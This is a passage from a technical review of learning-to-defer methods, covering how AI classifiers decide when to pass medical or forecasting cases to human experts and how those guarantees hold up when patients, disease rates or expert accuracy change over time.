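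By contrast, *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, from 2019, used only the software's confidence. The software diagnosed or ruled out pneumonia by itself in more than half of the test cases and passed the rest to a group of radiologists. The combination was more accurate than either alone, as can happen under Chow's rule when the expert is good at cases that are hard for the software. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, from 2026, the AI replaces one of two readers of eye photographs, and arbitration settles disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader. This reduced human reading, with comparable accuracy in some settings. The method does not need an estimate of when the expert is likely to be right.

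### The missing evidence from practice

The breast screening study from March 2026 mentioned earlier also routed cases by risk. Detection and recall rates both rose. This could be because the software was better, or because radiologists became more willing to recall women when their lists contained more cancers. The two rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

None of these studies followed a jointly trained classifier and rejector in routine use, so they don't show whether doctors are as accurate on the cases such a system sends them as they were on the cases in its training data. They also don't show whether doctors stay as accurate after months of seeing mostly deferred cases. The experiments on messages lasted one sitting, and most participants did not do the task professionally.

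A hospital could test the main assumption directly by sending a random half of its deferred cases to doctors in a separate, labelled queue and mixing the other half, unlabelled, into an ordinary list. The ordinary list would have to include cases the system could have handled alone, so the test would take up some of the doctors' time. If doctors were right on 85% of the unlabelled deferred cases, the hospital would need about 1,500 cases in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.5 percentage points, the size of the effect in the Serengeti experiment.

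## How guarantees fail when cases or experts change

When a hospital measures its doctors' accuracy on deferred cases, the result applies to its current patients and doctors. Both can change, and so can the cost of a doctor's time. Whether an earlier guarantee still holds depends on which of these has changed.

### What moves in the deferral rule

If consulting the expert costs a fee c, the best rule defers a case when:

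P(m = y | x) − c ≥ the highest P(y | x)

The table shows how four kinds of change affect this rule. The examples come from the first clinic, which starts with no fee:

| What changes | What moves in the rule | Example | New best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | Nothing | Type C grows from 10% to 40% of cases | Same as before |
| Relation of case to label | The highest P(y \| x), and often P(m = y \| x) | The classifier's accuracy on type A falls from 95% to 80% | Defer A as well as B |
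| Expert's accuracy | P(m = y \| x) | The expert's accuracy on type B falls from 85% to 60% | Keep everything |
| Cost of consulting | c | The fee rises from 0 to 0.20 | Keep everything |

The relation between case and label changes when the same x starts to indicate a different label. For example, a new variant of a disease might look like a harmless condition. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* lists this as a way confidence-based deferral can fail, because a model's confidence can be accurate for the training cases and wrong for later ones. In the table's example, a system that continued to keep type A cases rather than defer them would lose 10 percentage points on 60% of cases, or 6 points overall.

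A new fee is the easiest change to handle because the clinic knows what it is. If the system estimates the two accuracies separately, the clinic only has to subtract the new fee from the expert's accuracy. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting system that compares expected costs, including fees, before every forecast. On one real dataset, the share of forecasts it bought from experts ranged from 100% to 0%, depending on the fee. A clinic that ignored a new fee of 0.20 and kept deferring type B would have a total loss of 0.115 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.175, compared with 0.16 for a classifier that never defers.

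### When only the mix of cases changes

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common but P(y | x) stays the same. In deferral, P(m = y | x) must also stay the same. The best rule compares these two probabilities at each input separately, so it remains the best when the mix of inputs changes.

A trained system usually falls short of that rule. Let e(x) be the system's chance of a mistake at x, minus the best rule's. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times more common x is among the new cases than among the old ones, and let B be its largest value. Then:

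new excess loss = average of w(x) · e(x) over the old cases ≤ B × old excess loss

The inequality holds because e(x) is never negative. An excess loss of 0.01 can therefore become 0.2 if the largest ratio is 20. For example, suppose all the excess comes from a group that makes up 5% of patients, for whom the system picks a party 20 percentage points less likely to be right than the best choice. If the clinic later saw only that group, the excess would be 0.2. If the group's share doubled to 10%, the excess would be 0.02.

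Some bounds on surrogate losses grow more slowly with the ratio B. For the asymmetric softmax, B goes inside the square root in the earlier bound, so a ratio of 20 weakens a 2-point guarantee to 8.9 points rather than 40.

These bounds limit how much a system's error exceeds the best rule's error, but they don't limit its total error. If the clinic's mix changes to 30% type A, 30% type B and 40% type C, the best rule's error rate rises from 11.5% to 22%, although the rule still makes the best available choice for every patient.

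The requirement that P(m = y | x) stay the same is easy to overlook when the expert knows things that x does not include. In the earlier example, the expert's 50% accuracy on type C depended on one patient in five having a revealing history. If three in five had one, the expert's accuracy would be 70%, and the clinic should start to defer type C. The system could not detect this change in patients from its own data.

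### Limited models and unfamiliar cases

The derivation compares the system with the best choice at every input. A limited hypothesis class may contain no system that makes the best choice at every input, and then the best system in the class depends on the mix of cases.

Suppose the expert in the second clinic is away, so a linear classifier has to diagnose everyone. The most accurate one is right about all the adults but only half of the children, so its error rate is 20%. Its excess loss within the class is zero. If children then grow from 40% of patients to 90%, its error rate rises to 45%, while another linear classifier, which is right about all the children and half of the adults, would have an error rate of only 5%. Multiplying the original excess by the largest density ratio, 2.25, still gives zero, but the excess is now 40 points.

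In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) proved that unlimited data does not solve this problem. Their result applies to models that predict numbers, such as an expert's chance of being right. Suppose that one model in the class is never off by more than 0.1, so its average squared error is at most 0.01 under any mix of cases. If the largest ratio is 20, ordinary least-squares training can still choose a model whose average squared error on the new cases is almost 0.2. That model could be exactly right on 95% of the old cases and off by almost 0.45 on the other 5%. It looks slightly better than the good model on the old cases, but the new cases may all come from that 5%. They also give a training method that avoids this failure by comparing models only on cases where their predictions differ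 considerably.

This difficulty disappears if the class does contain the true relation. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation (2023)* notes that, with unlimited data, training on the old cases is then enough to find the best model for the new ones.

Cases that never occurred in training have an infinite density ratio, so the bound does not apply to them. If the clinic begins to admit infants and they make up 5% of its patients, its excess loss can rise by up to 5 points more than the bound allows for everyone else, even if its record on the old cases is perfect. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams (2023)* makes the same point about the algorithm and the router, and proposes adding a detector for unfamiliar cases. Developers would have to tune the detector, because the algorithm may still outperform the human on cases that are only slightly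 unfamiliar.

### When a disease becomes rarer

When the share of ill patients falls, the best deferral rule usually changes. If ill and healthy patients each look the same as before but a smaller share are ill, a patient with any given features x is less likely to be ill. Statisticians call this label shift.

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, show how large the effect can be. They asked eight AI models whether slices of brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident the models were. 1,206 slices came from 150 people who had been treated for brain tumours, and 70% of those slices showed an abnormality. Another 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers.

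On the patients' scans, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. The model correctly flagged 61.6% of abnormal slices and wrongly flagged 29.8% of normal ones. If those two rates stayed the same but only 100 in 1,000 slices were abnormal, it would give about 62 correct "yes" answers and 268 wrong ones, so 81% of its "yes" answers would be wrong. About 94% of its "no" answers would be right. Its stated confidence is higher for "yes" answers, so a system that kept only its most confident answers would keep mostly wrong ones.

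For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the patients and the volunteers. Differences in how the two sets of scans were made may explain part of this, but the calculation for Gemma uses only the patients' scans.

A test on the wrong population can also make a poor model look safe. InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on only 4.3% of the volunteers' slices, so it would meet a 5% error target on them without deferring any, but it missed 58% of the patients' abnormal slices.

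### Deferral on degraded images

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested deferral on retinal photographs after adding noise or blur. The dataset had 101,442 photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease. Two methods learned when to defer through a surrogate loss. One used the realizable-consistent loss of Mao and colleagues, and the other used a loss with the same form as the Mozannar–Sontag loss. Five other methods deferred when the classifier's estimated uncertainty was high.

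Both learned methods did badly on the degraded images. On noisy images, the method based on the Mozannar–Sontag loss tended to defer images that its classifier would have labeled correctly, so accuracy on the remaining images fell. With the other loss, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes led to fewer deferrals. The best method was SWAG, which samples several versions of a network's weights and defers when their predictions disagree. On noisy images, only SWAG and one other weight-sampling method became more accurate on the images they kept as they deferred more.

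This is limited evidence about learning to defer. Even on clean images, both learned methods became less accurate on the images they kept once they deferred more than about 15% or 40%. The experiment also had no expert. Wundram and Baumgartner gave deferral a fixed penalty and measured accuracy only on the kept images. A system could score poorly on this measure and still send the right images to a skilled doctor.

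They also tried photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, but none of the classifiers was accurate enough on them to make testing deferral worthwhile.

### When the expert changes

If the expert's accuracy changes and the system's routing does not, the avoidable loss on each misrouted case is the gap between the two accuracies. Suppose that the clinic's expert drops from 85% to 60% on type B. The system still defers those cases, so it is now right on:

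0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 81%

The classifier alone would be right on 84% of cases. Accuracy has fallen by 7.5 points, from 88.5% to 81%, but better routing could recover only 3 of them, because the expert is 10 points less accurate than the classifier on the 30% of cases that are deferred. The other 4.5 points are what the clinic used to gain from a better expert.

A change in the expert's accuracy matters for routing only if the expert's accuracy crosses the classifier's. If the expert had dropped to 75% on type B, the clinic would have lost 3 points, but deferring would still have been right. When the expert's accuracy crosses the classifier's, the resulting gap between the two is never larger than the change, because the classifier's accuracy lies between the expert's old and new values.

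An expert's improvement can go unnoticed. If the expert learned to diagnose 80% of type C cases, the system would lose 2 points by continuing to keep them. The clinic would have no record of the improvement, because the expert never sees those cases.

Staff turnover has the same effect as a sudden change in one expert. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer to a Population* that earlier systems need retraining whenever an expert changes. Their system adapts to a new expert using a small set of that person's answers.

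A deferral rule can change the expert's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy depends on how many cases the system has already deferred. The best rule then cannot treat each case separately. Suppose an expert is right on 85% of type B cases for the first 20 deferrals of the day and on 60% after that. If some type B cases benefit more from deferral than others, the clinic should save the first 20 deferrals for those, even if every deferral looks worthwhile by itself.

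Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a system to plan ahead in this way. It was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage on four image datasets. But the experts were simulated and tired quickly. In the test with 100 image classes, their accuracy could fall to between 40% and 50% within a session of 200 images, a far steeper decline than the studies of real radiologists found.

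### What certificates and proofs still cover

A held-out certificate is valid only if future cases come from the same population as the test cases, so Shen describes it as void under distribution shift.

A certificate that covers only the cases the classifier keeps is unaffected by a drop in the expert's accuracy, but it can fail when the mix of cases changes. The first clinic's best rule keeps types A and C and is wrong on 10% of them, however good the expert is. If the mix changes to 30% type A and 40% type C, the error rate on kept cases rises to 25%. A certificate for the whole system can fail after either change. The clinic's upper bound in the earlier example was 13.3%, but the true error rate would be 19% after the expert's decline and 22% after the change of mix.

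If only the mix has changed and the clinic knows the density ratios, it can reuse its old test by weighting each case by its ratio. Here the ratios are 0.5 for type A, 1 for type B and 4 for type C. Suppose that among 1,000 old cases, the system made 30 mistakes on type A, 45 on type B and 40 on type C. The weighted total is 15 + 45 + 160 = 220, which gives the correct new error rate of 22%. This estimate is less reliable than the old one because the 40 mistakes on type C account for most of it.

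*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates which guarantee that, on a new mix of cases, a system answers at least a certain share of cases and is wrong on at most a certain share of its answers. If developers know the density ratios, they can use labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones to certify a system that meets both targets with some room to spare. If they know only an upper limit on the ratios, no method can do this reliably for every possible shift, however much data it has. For example, exact images rarely recur, so the new mix could favour images that the system gets wrong without the data revealing it.

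In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues' method issued certificates in 583 when given the ratios. When the method had to estimate the ratios for groups of cases chosen in advance, its cautious estimates reduced that number to 8. None of these certificates was wrong. A simpler method that used estimates without such a guarantee significantly violated its claimed limits in 662 settings.

A formal proof about a network depends only on its weights, so it remains valid under all four changes in the table, but what it means for patients may change. Suppose a hospital has proved that its system defers every patient aged 0 to 2 years, and then begins to record infants' ages in months. An 18-month-old now has the value 18, so the proof no longer covers that child. The proof also remains valid when the doctor changes, but deferring may no longer be the right decision, as with the two hospitals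 described earlier.

### A rejector that follows the expert over time

Mou and colleagues tested whether a system can learn to follow expert drift, using the deferral rule mentioned earlier in which the expert's accuracy depends on the time, t:

r(x, t) = 1 when P_t(m = y | x) ≥ the highest P(y | x)

They compared an ordinary system that ignores time with two that account for it. The per-step system has a separate deferral output for each position in a session, such as the tenth image. The recurrent system processes cases in order and carries information from one to the next, including whether the expert's last known answer was right. During training, it receives the outcome of every case. In use, it receives outcomes only for deferred cases and otherwise keeps the most recent one.

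All three systems use the Mozannar–Sontag loss. Mou and colleagues proved that the per-step version is Bayes consistent. The recurrent version is also Bayes consistent if the network can represent the necessary probabilities and past cases provide no further information about the current label.

For the first test, they took accuracy curves from three people who had labelled CIFAR-10 images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 of 200 images and then got much worse. Another had a temporary lapse, and the third had a milder decline. Mou and colleagues simulated experts with these curves over sessions of 50 images, and also replayed the three people's real answers. The table gives the percentage of images that each system got right:

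| Expert's answers | System | Late collapse | Temporary lapse | Milder decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Time-blind | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Simulated | Per-step | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Simulated | Recurrent | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Real | Time-blind | 87.7 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Real | Per-step | 92.2 | 90.7 | 95.6 |
| Real | Recurrent | 91.5 | 90.8 | 96.1 |

With real answers, the recurrent system gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the time-blind one. The 95% interval for the smallest gain runs from −0.3 to 1.9, so that gain could be due to chance.

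The replay shows that the method works when a person's mistakes also depend on the image, a dependence the simulation ignores. It does not show that drift is predictable from one day to the next, because the accuracy curves came from the same 200 answers that Mou and colleagues replayed. The systems therefore already had information about when each person would get worse. These three people were also among the 18 labellers mentioned earlier whose accuracy fell unusually far within a session.

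The second test used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. The simulated radiologist's accuracy followed a pattern from a study of 117,402 radiology reports, in which trainees' drafts needed more correction as the day went on. The third test used the same hate-speech dataset as Mozannar and Sontag, with three invented patterns of drift over ten tweets. Results for the X-rays are the chance that the system scores a random case with a finding above a random case without it:

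| Test | Time-blind | Per-step | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, general pattern | 79.2% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| X-rays, emergency department pattern | 77.4% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Tweets, accuracy falls from 100% to 55% | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Tweets, accuracy rises briefly, then falls | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, accuracy improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

The X-ray systems in the table each had a separate model for every weekday, so even the time-blind one could adjust to differences between days. The time-aware systems gained by following changes within a day. Both deferred more when the radiologist was accurate and less as the radiologist tired, while the time-blind system deferred at an almost constant rate.

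However, Mou and colleagues had to exaggerate the radiologist's drift. When they scaled it to the range of accuracies seen in individual radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%, it was too small to change the deferral decisions over a week. They then amplified it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. The experiment shows that a rejector can follow large swings in accuracy, but not that radiologists' accuracy varies enough to make this worthwhile.

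Feedback on the expert's answers added little when the expert followed the learned pattern. In the simulated CIFAR-10 test, withholding this feedback from the recurrent system reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, because the position in the session already provided most of the information the system needed.

Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five images in a row, without retraining the systems. During these dips, feedback improved the recurrent system's accuracy by only 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three experts. The per-step system, which receives no feedback, beat the recurrent system during the dips for two of the experts and matched it for the third.

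The recurrent system was also less reliable in sessions longer than those in its training data. When the expert with the milder decline lost another 10 points of accuracy after the 50th image, the recurrent system did 1.6 points worse than the time-blind system over the next ten images. The per-step system reused its last deferral output and stayed 0.2 points ahead of the time-blind system.

A system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert gets no new feedback about that expert, so it cannot detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

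## Guarantees that allow experts and cases to change

To check whether a tired expert has recovered, a system has to send that expert test cases, some of which the model or another expert would handle better. Researchers in online learning study how to balance this loss against the value of the information gained. In online learning, cases arrive one at a time and the system updates as they arrive. Researchers usually measure its success by regret, which is the system's total loss over T cases minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero.

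Suppose the first clinic's expert has dropped from 85% to 60% accuracy on type B cases, so the system now handles those cases itself. If the expert then recovers, the clinic won't know that its accuracy on type B cases is 15 percentage points lower than it could be. Sending one type B case in 20 to the expert at random would have lowered accuracy on type B by half a point while the expert was tired, but after 600 type B cases the clinic would have 30 new answers from the expert. A recovered expert would get about 25 of them right and a tired one about 18, which is usually enough to tell the two apart.

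Exploration means trying an option that currently looks worse. How much exploration a system needs depends on what it can observe without asking an expert.

### An algorithm for experts who come and go

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, give an algorithm for a pool of experts that changes from case to case. Each round has four steps:

1. A case x arrives, along with a list of the experts who are available.
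2. The case has a correct label, which follows a fixed but unknown probability distribution given the input.
3. The system names a class or picks one of the available experts.
4. The system pays the cost of that choice and finds out whether the answer was right.

The feedback does not reveal the correct class when the system predicts the wrong one, and it never reveals how the other experts would have answered.

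The theory requires every cost to lie between 0 and 1, so Dang and colleagues divide the cost of asking an expert, including the fee, by 1 plus the fee. This can change the best decision. At a fee of 0.20, deferring a type B case costs 0.35 and keeping it costs 0.30, so the system should keep it. The division lowers the cost of deferring to 0.35 / 1.20 ≈ 0.29, so the system should now defer.

The system usually takes the action with the highest score, but with probability γ it picks an available action at random. For case t, γ is t^(−1/3), capped at 1/2, so it falls to 10% by the 1,000th case and 1% by the millionth. About 150 of the first 1,000 choices are therefore random, and many of them are not deferrals. With three possible diagnoses and one doctor, three quarters of the random choices would be diagnoses, so more than 100 patients would be given a diagnosis picked at random. A hospital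 could hardly allow that, though it may be acceptable for sorting news stories.

Choosing experts at random lets the algorithm correct for the answers it does not collect. If an expert had a 5% chance of getting a case and did get it, the algorithm counts the result 20 times. On average, this gives the same total as asking that expert every time. However, a single answer can then have a large influence, which makes learning noisy.

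The surrogate loss resembles the earlier losses for several experts, but it includes only those who are available:

L = Φ(true class) + Σ (1 − c_j) · Φ(expert j)

Here c_j is the cost of expert j's answer, and Φ(a) is the sum of max(0, 1 + score) over every available action except a. The scores of the available actions must add up to zero. When the list of experts changes, the algorithm subtracts the average score from each score to bring the sum back to zero, which keeps the scores in the same order. It then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the estimated loss, and shrinks them if they exceed a size limit B.

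With K available actions, the surrogate is lowest when the best action scores K − 1 and all the others score −1. For type B with three diagnoses, deferral should score 3 and each diagnosis −1, which gives an average surrogate loss of 4.0. If the most likely diagnosis scored 3 instead, the surrogate loss would be 4.6. The excess of 0.6 is larger than the excess deferral loss of 0.15, as the theory requires. Dang and colleagues prove an online counterpart of the H-consistency bounds, which for this surrogate becomes:

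deferral regret ≤ surrogate regret + sum of all the γ values

This version assumes that the surrogate's minimizability gap is zero. The surrogate is convex in the weights of a linear model, so standard gradient descent results bound the surrogate regret.

### What the bound promises

Both terms on the right grow in proportion to T^(2/3), so the expected deferral regret is at most a constant times:

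(B · N^(3/2) · ρ + 1) · T^(2/3)

N is the number of classes plus the number of experts, and ρ is an upper limit on the size of the inputs. Dividing T^(2/3) by the number of cases, T, gives an average regret of 0.1 per case after 1,000 cases and 0.01 after a million, ignoring constant factors.

The constants are large, though. With three diagnoses and one doctor, N = 4. Dang and colleagues show that B = N is large enough to represent the best scores at any single input, and ρ is at least 1. The factor in front of T^(2/3) is then about 32, which raises 0.01 to 0.32, and the constants in the proof nearly triple that. The algorithm may learn much faster than this, but the theorem does not guarantee it for any number of patients a clinic is likely to see.

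Under an extra condition, the bound improves to the order of √T, or 0.001 per case after a million cases, ignoring constants. The condition gives each class a value equal to its probability, and each expert a value of 1 minus their expected cost. The best action must then account for at least 1 − 1/√T of the total value in every round, which is 99% for 10,000 cases. An expert can account for at most half, because the class probabilities already add up to 1 and an expert's value is at most 1. The faster rate therefore applies only when one class is nearly certain and every expert has almost no value, so there is no reason to defer. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as a theoretical low-noise regime and don't claim that their experiments meet it.

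The T^(2/3) bound has four main assumptions:

- Every score is a linear function of the input.
- The probability of each label given the input stays fixed, although the inputs can come in any order.
- The cases, the available experts and their costs do not depend on the system's earlier choices. An expert who tires because the system defers too often breaks this assumption.
- The minimizability gap is zero, so a single linear model reaches the lowest possible surrogate loss on every case.

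The last assumption is very demanding. If each case has a single best action, each action's score must be exactly K − 1 on the cases where it is best and −1 on all others. A linear score can do this for a few separate categories, such as types A, B and C, but not when the best action depends on a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, because it cannot jump between the two values. In the second clinic, with adults and children, the gap is 0.6 per case even though a linear system with no errors exists. The bound would therefore allow an error rate of 60%, however long the algorithm ran.

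Matching the best fixed rule is also a limited guarantee when an expert's accuracy changes. Suppose the first clinic's expert is right on 85% of type B cases in the first half of the year and 60% in the second. The best fixed rule based on case type defers all of them and gets 72.5% right. Switching to the classifier in July would get 77.5% right. A system with no regret could therefore still do 5 percentage points worse on type B than one that switches, or 1.5 points worse overall. Dang and colleagues allow the input to include the time, but a linear score can only rise or fall with time at a constant rate, so it would not fit an expert who tires and then recovers. No system could guarantee matching a completely unrestricted sequence of rules, because such a sequence could fit every random label after the fact.

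Dang and colleagues tested their system on 100,000 Reuters news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts knew two categories, and the experts' specialities and availability changed over time. The system kept picking experts who were accurate on the stories it sent them, and its overall accuracy rose.

Another test used human labels for noisy CIFAR-10 images, with extra errors added so that each of three experts was right on about 44% of images. The learned system was right on 65.2%, while a method that deferred whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50% and then chose an expert at random was right on 61.5%. The learned system deferred about 95% of images and the other method 55%. The averages imply that the learned system was right on only about one in seven of the images it kept, so the improvement came from choosing the right expert, not from dividing work between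 people and the machine. The experts did not change in this test, and the classifier was a deep network, which the theorem does not cover.

### When only the expert can supply labels

A system may also lack feedback on its own accuracy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose answers go either to the user or to a queue for expert review. The system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it defers, and only after an expert has reviewed that answer in the queue.

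The model answers each question 20 times, and the system uses the share of answers that agree as a confidence level. The model's accuracy at each level is unknown at the start. If the system relied on the average accuracy so far, a few lucky answers could make a level look reliable. The system would then accept every answer at that level and never receive another label that could correct the mistake.

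Saketos and colleagues' solution is a pessimistic algorithm, KL-PBD. It uses a lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy, so it defers until there is good evidence that the model is reliable. For example, if a review costs a quarter as much as a wrong answer and there is no queue, then over 100,000 questions the model would have to give 49 right answers in a row at a given level before the algorithm accepted one without review.

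The system also incurs a penalty for each waiting question, so it requires less accuracy from the model as the queue grows. It may therefore accept an answer on a busy afternoon that it would otherwise have sent for review.

Saketos and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that knows the model's accuracy at every level and faces the same kind of queue. If there are K levels and each level's accuracy is at least γ away from every threshold it is compared with, regret grows no faster than K · log(T) / γ. (This γ is unrelated to the exploration rate above.) Without that separation, regret grows roughly as √(K · T). They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. These rates are better than T^(2/3), but the setting is simpler because the experts are always right, and the questions and the model's accuracy come from a distribution that does not change.

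They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. On MedMCQA, the share of answers that agreed was a poor guide to accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two models in the main tests was right only 79% of the time, and the smaller 68%. A system that trusted the agreement score without correcting it had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of the algorithm. The score was more informative on the mathematics problems, where trusting it uncorrected did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six tests, as little as a quarter of that of the version in the theorems.

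### When outcomes arrive anyway

In forecasting, the outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature, usually becomes known whether or not the system has asked an expert. The forecasting system of Montreuil and colleagues uses this, along with an archive of every expert's past forecasts and the corresponding outcomes.

Their model separates what the experts share from what is particular to each. It also includes a hidden regime, such as ordinary or unusual weather, that can change how the experts behave. One expert's forecast therefore provides information about the others. If two experts' deviations from a reference forecast have a correlation of 0.8 within a regime, observing one removes 64% of the variance in the system's estimate of the other. The system can then detect some recoveries without asking the expert who has recovered. It cannot detect a change in one expert that does not show up in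 the outcomes or the other experts' forecasts.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than √T without exploration. They measure regret against a forecaster that has the same information, knows the true probabilities and may switch experts in every round, which is a tougher comparison than a fixed rule. The bound holds if one of the candidate models is exactly right and the system's observations reveal the differences in cost between experts. It also holds if some candidates are accurate to within an error of order 1/T and the archive is long enough to rule out the bad ones. Both sets of conditions are strong requirements for a model of human behaviour, and the tests used other forecasting models as experts rather than people.

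On data from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, the system had a lower average cost than eight methods designed for partial feedback. The difference was largest in Jena, where its cost was 2.502, compared with 2.768 for the best alternative. In Delhi, where each forecast had a fee, it consulted an expert in only 8 of 472 rounds. Adding exploration to the same model raised the cost in Jena to 2.766 with one method and 3.071 with another, so asking at random can be wasteful when the outcomes already provide the information.

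A system that sees every outcome can also learn to correct an expert. Suppose an expert's temperature forecasts are 2 degrees too high on average, and their mean squared error is 5 with this bias and 1 without it. The expert also charges a fee of 1, so asking gives a total loss of 6. If the system's own forecast has a mean squared error of 3, asking is not worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile once the system learns to subtract 2 degrees from the expert's forecasts, which reduces the total loss from asking to 2.

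The system must buy forecasts to learn the correction. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* explains that it may stop buying them before the correction has improved, because the first corrections are poor and make the expert look too expensive. The paper's algorithm limits the total error from unfinished corrections and allows for that error when evaluating an expert. It also gives experts a bonus while its estimates of them are still uncertain.

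With high probability, the method's regret after T cases is at most of order √T · log(T + 1). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.014 per case after a million cases. Regret is measured against someone who knows the true probabilities and picks the best expert and correction for each case. The theorem assumes that the best correction and the resulting error both follow fixed linear models of known features, and that asking for a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The second assumption is reasonable for weather forecasts but less so for a doctor's diagnosis, which may lead to treatment that changes the outcome.

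In four tests, the method had a lower cost than seven alternatives that used the experts' forecasts unchanged. In the Jena test, for example, its cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best alternative. Most of the improvement seems to come from correcting the experts' forecasts. A simpler method of choosing experts did equally well in three of the four tests when it used the same corrections.

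### Experts the system has never met

None of these regret bounds covers a doctor who has just joined a hospital. The system of Tailor and colleagues can adapt to a new doctor from a few of that doctor's past answers. The best deferral rule is the usual one, but with this doctor's accuracy in place of the average doctor's.

Suppose half of the clinic's doctors are right on 85% of type B cases and the other half on 60%. A system using only their average accuracy, 72.5%, would defer type B cases to all of them. A system that could distinguish the two groups would defer only to the more accurate half and get 77.5% of type B cases right overall.

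Tailor and colleagues extend both the Mozannar–Sontag loss and the one-versus-all loss to this setting and prove that both extensions are consistent. The guarantee holds only if experts come from the same population as those in the training data and that population does not change. A doctor trained in a different tradition, or one whose skill is declining through illness, could fall outside that population.

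Consistency also does not determine how many answers the system needs from each new doctor. Suppose the clinic has ten answers from each doctor on type B cases and treats anyone with at least eight right as one of the better doctors. It would misjudge about one in six of the better doctors and one in six of the others. Tailor and colleagues' system can also learn from other cases, and one version gives more weight to past answers on cases similar to the current one. But a few answers can't reveal much about a doctor's performance on rare conditions.

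### Accuracy that depends on the workload

Ordinary regret is a poor measure when deferral tires the expert. It compares two rules on the same sequence of cases and expert answers, but under a rule that deferred less, the expert would have been fresher and answered differently. Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem for queues by letting the ideal policy build up its own queue. For fatigue, the comparison would similarly have to let each rule's own deferrals determine how tired the expert is.

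Zhang and colleagues present a system that plans around the expert's fatigue, but they list no regret bound among their contributions. Their simulated expert warms up and then tires. Under one of their example settings, in a session of 200 images, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 deferred images, falls to 85% after 75, and settles near 70%. The system's decisions affect how quickly the expert tires, whereas the rejector of Mou and colleagues follows a drift that happens regardless of its decisions.

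During training, a penalty rises when the system defers more or less often than its developers want. For example, to have the system handle about 40% of images itself, they set the allowed share of deferrals at 55% to 65%. The training experts have randomly chosen fatigue curves, so the system does not need to fit a curve to each new person. Without retraining the system, Zhang and colleagues also tested it on experts who hardly tired and experts who tired quickly, and report that it still adapted well.

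The simulation makes fatigue easier to track than in a hospital. Only deferred cases tire the expert, who does not recover until the next session and is equally likely to make a mistake on any image. A radiologist who also had a regular worklist would tire from cases the system did not count.
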